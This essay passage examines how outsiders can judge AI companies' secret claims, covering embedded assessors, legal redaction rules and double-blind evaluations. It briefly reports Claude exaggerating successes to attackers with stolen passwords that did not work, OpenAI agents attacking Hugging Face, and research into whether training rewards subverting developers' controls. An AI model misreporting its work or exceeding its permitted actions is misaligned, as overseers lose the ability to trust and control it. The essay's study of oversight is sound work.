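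OpenAI's board had evidence when it made its claim about Altman, and the employees who assumed otherwise were wrong. Whether the evidence was good enough is still in dispute, and even a director who believed all of it could have thought dismissal a mistake. The case also shows that a speaker with real evidence can lose badly by withholding it. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman had no shares in the company, which made their claim more credible than most, but their audience had jobs and shares that depended on disbelieving it.

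### The espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. The company said the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few points. Security researchers complained that the report contained no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses, domain names or files that the attackers had used. Other companies normally use these to check their own records for signs of the same intruders.

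Some of the silence has an innocent explanation, since victims may not want publicity and attackers who work through Claude leave much of their trail in Anthropic's logs. But Anthropic could have published at least the addresses without naming victims, so critics had reason to count the omission against it. Anthropic also corrected its announcement a day later. It had said the attackers made thousands of requests per second, but they had made thousands in total, often several per second.

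The most believable part of Anthropic's account was an admission that made its own product look bad. Claude had often exaggerated its successes to the attackers, for example by presenting stolen passwords that didn't work. AISI's tests the following spring made the general story more plausible by showing that a newer model could carry out long attacks by itself. The tests provide no evidence about who was behind this campaign, which is the part outsiders can least check.

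### Accusations of copying

Companies can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, but did not publish it. DeepSeek later said, in material published with a paper in Nature, that it had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples to train its R1 model, but that the web pages used to train an earlier model contained many answers written by OpenAI's systems. Both accounts could be largely true, because a model can pick up a rival's answers from the public web without anyone intending to copy it.

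Anthropic was more specific in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000, under 1%, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three. An outsider who heard only that "DeepSeek and others" had made 16 million exchanges would overestimate DeepSeek's share.

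Anthropic's accusation is better than OpenAI's because its numbers are precise enough that they could turn out to be wrong. But Anthropic kept the logs behind them, and it gains if governments restrict its Chinese rivals. Still, it could fairly say that explaining exactly how it identified the accounts would help the next group avoid detection.

| Claim | Evidence withheld | Speaker's motive | Later check | Result |
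|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos found thousands of serious flaws (Anthropic, 2026) | Details of over 99% of them | Sales, reputation for safety | Outside reviewers, maintainers' fixes, a hash ledger | Thousands of real flaws, severity partly overstated |
| GPT-2 was too risky to release in full (OpenAI, 2019) | The full model | Publicity, caution | A copy by outsiders, then full release | Ability confirmed, no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 |
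| Altman was not candid (OpenAI's board, 2023) | Examples and documents | Defending its decision | Law firm's review, a director's account, a deposition | Evidence existed, its strength is disputed |
| Chinese state hackers used Claude (Anthropic, 2025) | Technical indicators, victims' names | Reputation, influence on policy | Later tests of what AI can do | Plausible, attribution unconfirmed in public |
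| Chinese rivals copied models (OpenAI, 2025, and Anthropic, 2026) | Account logs, detection methods | Protecting products, restricting rivals | DeepSeek's partial denial | Disputed |

The secrecy around Mythos and GPT-2 weakened without anyone forcing the companies to release their records, because maintainers fixed the flaws and other people trained similar models. Account logs don't become public that way. Until someone independent reads them, outsiders can judge an accusation by little more than the accuser's record and how specific the accusation is.

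## Ways to check a secret AI claim without publishing it

A company that won't publish its evidence can still show it to a checker who will report on it. What outsiders gain depends on what the checker sees, who pays for the work, who can cut or delay the findings, and how much of the reasoning is published.

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company monitors all internal use of a model or how staff respond to a warning. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior,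 wanted an embedded role itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

### Assessors with a desk inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with staff-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's reason was that it can't publish everything, because some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team was six people working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

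A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms on which Anthropic gives METR, an independent assessor, employee-level access. METR's tools roughly match those of Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the assessors as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, and it can demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

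Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and delay publication. The terms vary by assessor.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
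| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the assessor sees | Internal tools, roughly on par with the company's risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts of past runs |
| What the company can remove | Preset categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Non-public information, and every result on models used only inside OpenAI |
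| What the assessor can say about the gaps | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How the redactions affect its conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether the limits affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the assessors' access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each assessor and decides on each request for more access. Transluce also can't publish anything about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because outsiders know least about those models. But the full findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will read the findings withheld from the public.

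Limits on talking to staff also weaken these checks. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes another rule, under which Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

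That rule is sensible because office gossip can be wrong. It also means that an engineer who disagrees with the official account can't simply tell the public so through the assessor. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo Research may report the refusal, which at least shows outsiders where to be suspicious. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

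METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), especially failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it computes, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. Even excellent findings from Goodfire could give the public little reason to change its mind, because OpenAI will hear most of them first and the public may never hear some.

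### What survives the redactions

METR had begun one long assessment at Anthropic two months before the company announced the October terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews, and read internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised them.

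METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, a much broader power than the October terms give it. The company said the evidence could speed up other AI developers, which is believable, but it would also have said this if the evidence were embarrassing.

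METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table works like a Vaughn index, except that METR, which had read the files, wrote it instead of the party withholding them. That removes much of the temptation to describe missing material vaguely, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without giving away the secret. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

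Outsiders still learned something they could not have learned from Anthropic. Brinsa recounts that the company's public risk report in August described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was only slightly under double, and the company thought a true figure above double was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to double.

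METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. An assessor who could only answer "confirmed" or "not confirmed" could not have conveyed that distinction. The review came out on November 5, so the public waited almost four months to read a second opinion on those models.

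An outside reviewer can check a document's redactions if it has seen both versions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided the unredacted text, and METR evaluated the redactions as well as the argument. An outsider who trusts METR can then treat a redaction as probably legitimate. Any company that already employs an outside reviewer could add this check at little cost.

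### What dependence on the company costs

In the example where an outsider's belief started at 20%, the appeal alone raised it to 28%. Suppose an assessor then reads the evidence, and confirms true claims 90% of the time and false ones 15% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.15, or 6, so a confirmation raises the odds from about 0.40 to 2.4 and the belief to about 70%. In the same 100 disputes, 67 speakers made the appeal, 19 of them with real evidence. The assessor confirms about 17 of those 19 and about 7 of the other 48, so about 17 of the 24 confirmed claims have real evidence behind them.

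The 15% stands for honest mistakes. An assessor who depends on the company can fail in a second way, by finding a problem and keeping quiet about it. If the assessor suppresses a share s of the problems it finds, then:

share of false claims confirmed = 0.15 + 0.85 × s

| Problems found but kept quiet (s) | False claims confirmed | Belief after a confirmation | Belief after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
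| 0% | 15% | 70% | 4% |
| 20% | 32% | 53% | 6% |
| 50% | 58% | 38% | 9% |
| 80% | 83% | 30% | 19% |

Confirmation from an assessor that suppresses half of what it finds is weak evidence, raising an outsider's confidence in the company's claim only from 28% to 38%. Its objections are still strong evidence, because such an assessor seldom objects without good reason.

Nobody has measured s for a real assessor, but METR has published more about its own position than most assessors would. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR admitted that its need for good relations with companies had affected its judgment calls. It set a fairly high bar for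 contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly answers no. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, METR works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has at the company. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit.

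These are good reasons to put s above zero, but METR's public objections are a reason to keep it low. METR questioned in print whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the warning threshold, and it said the company could have worded its public estimate of research speed more informatively. An assessor that hid most problems would rarely publish objections like these. Something like the 20% row seems fair for METR, and an assessor with no published disagreements should get a worse one.

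Companies can also keep bad findings from the public by withdrawing from an assessment. In the early 2026 exercise, METR let any participant withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and quit. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced their assessors at the start, so people will notice if a promised report never arrives. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the four questions it will examine, including whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls. Readers will therefore be able to see if the final reports leave one unanswered.

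### Grading the audit

"Independently assessed" can describe six weeks with a few files or a permanent team with free access to the building. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors published a proposal called *Frontier AI Auditing*. Brundage led the 2020 paper on verifiable claims and has since founded AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits. The proposal defines an audit as a third party rigorously verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

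The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which auditors must trust much of what the company supplies. The highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Transluce's six-week pilot belongs near the bottom of this scale, and METR's arrangement at Anthropic somewhat higher.

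Grading audits would help outsiders because low-level and high-level audits catch different errors. Suppose two-thirds of false safety claims are honest mistakes and one-third are deliberate. A low-level audit might miss 10% of the mistakes and 80% of the deceptions. It would then confirm a third of all false claims, and its approval would raise an outsider's confidence in a claim from 28% to 52%. An audit that missed only 10% of each would raise it to 78%. The figures are invented, but they show why a company's staff might honestly feel that an auditor had checked everything while an outsider, who can't rule out deception, should remain doubtful.

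Nobody has audited an AI company at the top level. A company could also advertise a low grade as proof that the audit found no problems, much as food makers advertise weak certifications, unless the grade and its limits appear next to every mention of the audit.

### What the law lets companies black out

Embedded assessors work under contracts that the company negotiated. Legislators can set minimum rules instead, and three sets of rules now deal with redaction.

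California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new models. A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But it must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These descriptions are close to a gist required by statute. They are weaker than a Vaughn index in one respect, because no judge reviews the justification unless the state attorney general brings a case.

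The state's Office of Emergency Services receives information that the public does not. Large developers must regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, and the office is to publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for counting as large.

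New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 let developers publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions" but had them give the attorney general, on request, a copy redacted only as federal law required. A later rewrite brought the act much closer to California's law, though developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

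The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives regulators much more information than it gives the public. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their full safety framework. They also send a report on each of their most advanced models by the time it goes on the market, with cuts only where national security law requires them. They publish summaries where these are needed to deal with the risks. Companies may leave out of the summaries anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, and the code doesn't require them to explain each cut.

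A citizen under the EU code therefore has to infer what they can from the regulator's silence. Suppose officials who had the full report would publicly intervene in 40% of cases where a safety claim was false and, by mistake, in 5% of cases where it was true. Silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, about 1.6, which would raise an outsider's confidence in the claim from 28% to 39%. That is useful evidence, but much weaker than a signed opinion. If officials are short of staff and would catch only 10% of false claims, the ratio falls to about 1.06 and an outsider can ignore their silence.

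### Proof without disclosure

All of these arrangements require outsiders to trust someone's reading of the evidence. Some technical methods replace part of that trust with a calculation or a sealed machine.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind tested one of its smaller models, a Gemini Flash Lite, on questions that Google could not see. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that a model's score is worthless if the model was trained on the test questions. Previously, either the outside evaluator had to show the company its questions, or the company had to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In the pilot, both the questions and the weights stayed private. The partners were Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the nonprofits OpenMined and MLCommons, and Brundage's AVERI.

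The pilot used confidential computing, which generally works like this:

1. Both sides agree on a testing program and inspect it.
2. A server loads the program into a sealed area of memory that the server's owner can't read.
3. The server's chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
4. Each side checks the signature, then sends in its own files in encrypted form.
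5. The program runs the test and releases only the result that both sides agreed to release.

The result is only as trustworthy as the chip and whoever has access to it. In October 2025 academic researchers extracted signing keys from current Intel server chips with equipment costing under $1,000, though they needed physical access to the machine. In the DeepMind pilot, Google ran the cloud on which its own model was tested. That casts little doubt on the pilot, because Google had very little to gain from cheating on a small model and a great deal to lose as a seller of secure computing. But it would be a reason to use someone else's machines if the score decided whether a dangerous model could go on sale.

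A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. It convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. A simple version concerns a secret number x. Everyone knows g and y, where y = g^x, in a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work back from y to x. The prover wants to show that they know x:

1. The prover picks a random number r and sends t = g^r.
2. The checker flips a coin, and asks for r on heads or for r + x on tails.
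3. The checker confirms that g^r equals t, or that g^(r + x) equals t × y.

In each round, the prover picks a new random number r, and the checker asks for either r or r + x, where x is the secret number. Anyone who could answer both questions could subtract one answer from the other to get x, so a cheat who doesn't know x can prepare for only one and gets caught in half the rounds on average. After 20 rounds, the chance of fooling the checker is about one in a million. The checker never learns x, because r and r + x each look like a random number and the prover never gives both for the same r.

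An AI company can publish a hash commitment to its model's secret weights, then prove, without revealing the weights, that they gave certain answers to certain questions. A company that swapped in a better-behaved model for the test would be unable to produce a valid proof. But producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so published demonstrations have mostly used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

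| Claim | Sealed-machine test | Zero-knowledge proof | Embedded assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model got this score on this test | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes | Yes, if the assessor is honest and careful |
| Customers are using the same model | Only if the company also serves them from sealed machines | Only if it proves its answers to them too | Can investigate |
| The company left out no worse result | No | No | Can investigate |
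| The test measures the danger that matters | No | No | Can give an expert opinion |
| Withholding or banning the model was right | No | No | Can give an opinion, with no special authority |

The technical methods work best for checking narrow factual claims and worst for catching omissions, since a company can still choose which sealed tests to announce. They work better alongside an assessor, who could use their limited time to look for missing tests if a machine had already verified the reported ones.

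No method can check the claim in the last row, because whether a decision is wise depends on facts outside the file and on what people value. Suppose a proof established that a model can break into 30% of the systems in some test. Holding it back for six months might prevent $2 billion in damage from attacks, but might also delay $3 billion worth of repairs and other useful work. Two people could accept the proof and still disagree about whether to hold the model back. One might expect rivals to release an equally capable model next month, and so think the delay would prevent almost no damage. The other might think damage to hospitals should count several times over, and would hold the model back even if they accepted both figures.

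An outsider who thinks there is a 50% chance that the stated fact justifies the decision would be only 50% confident in the whole appeal, even after a flawless proof that the evidence is real and supports the fact.
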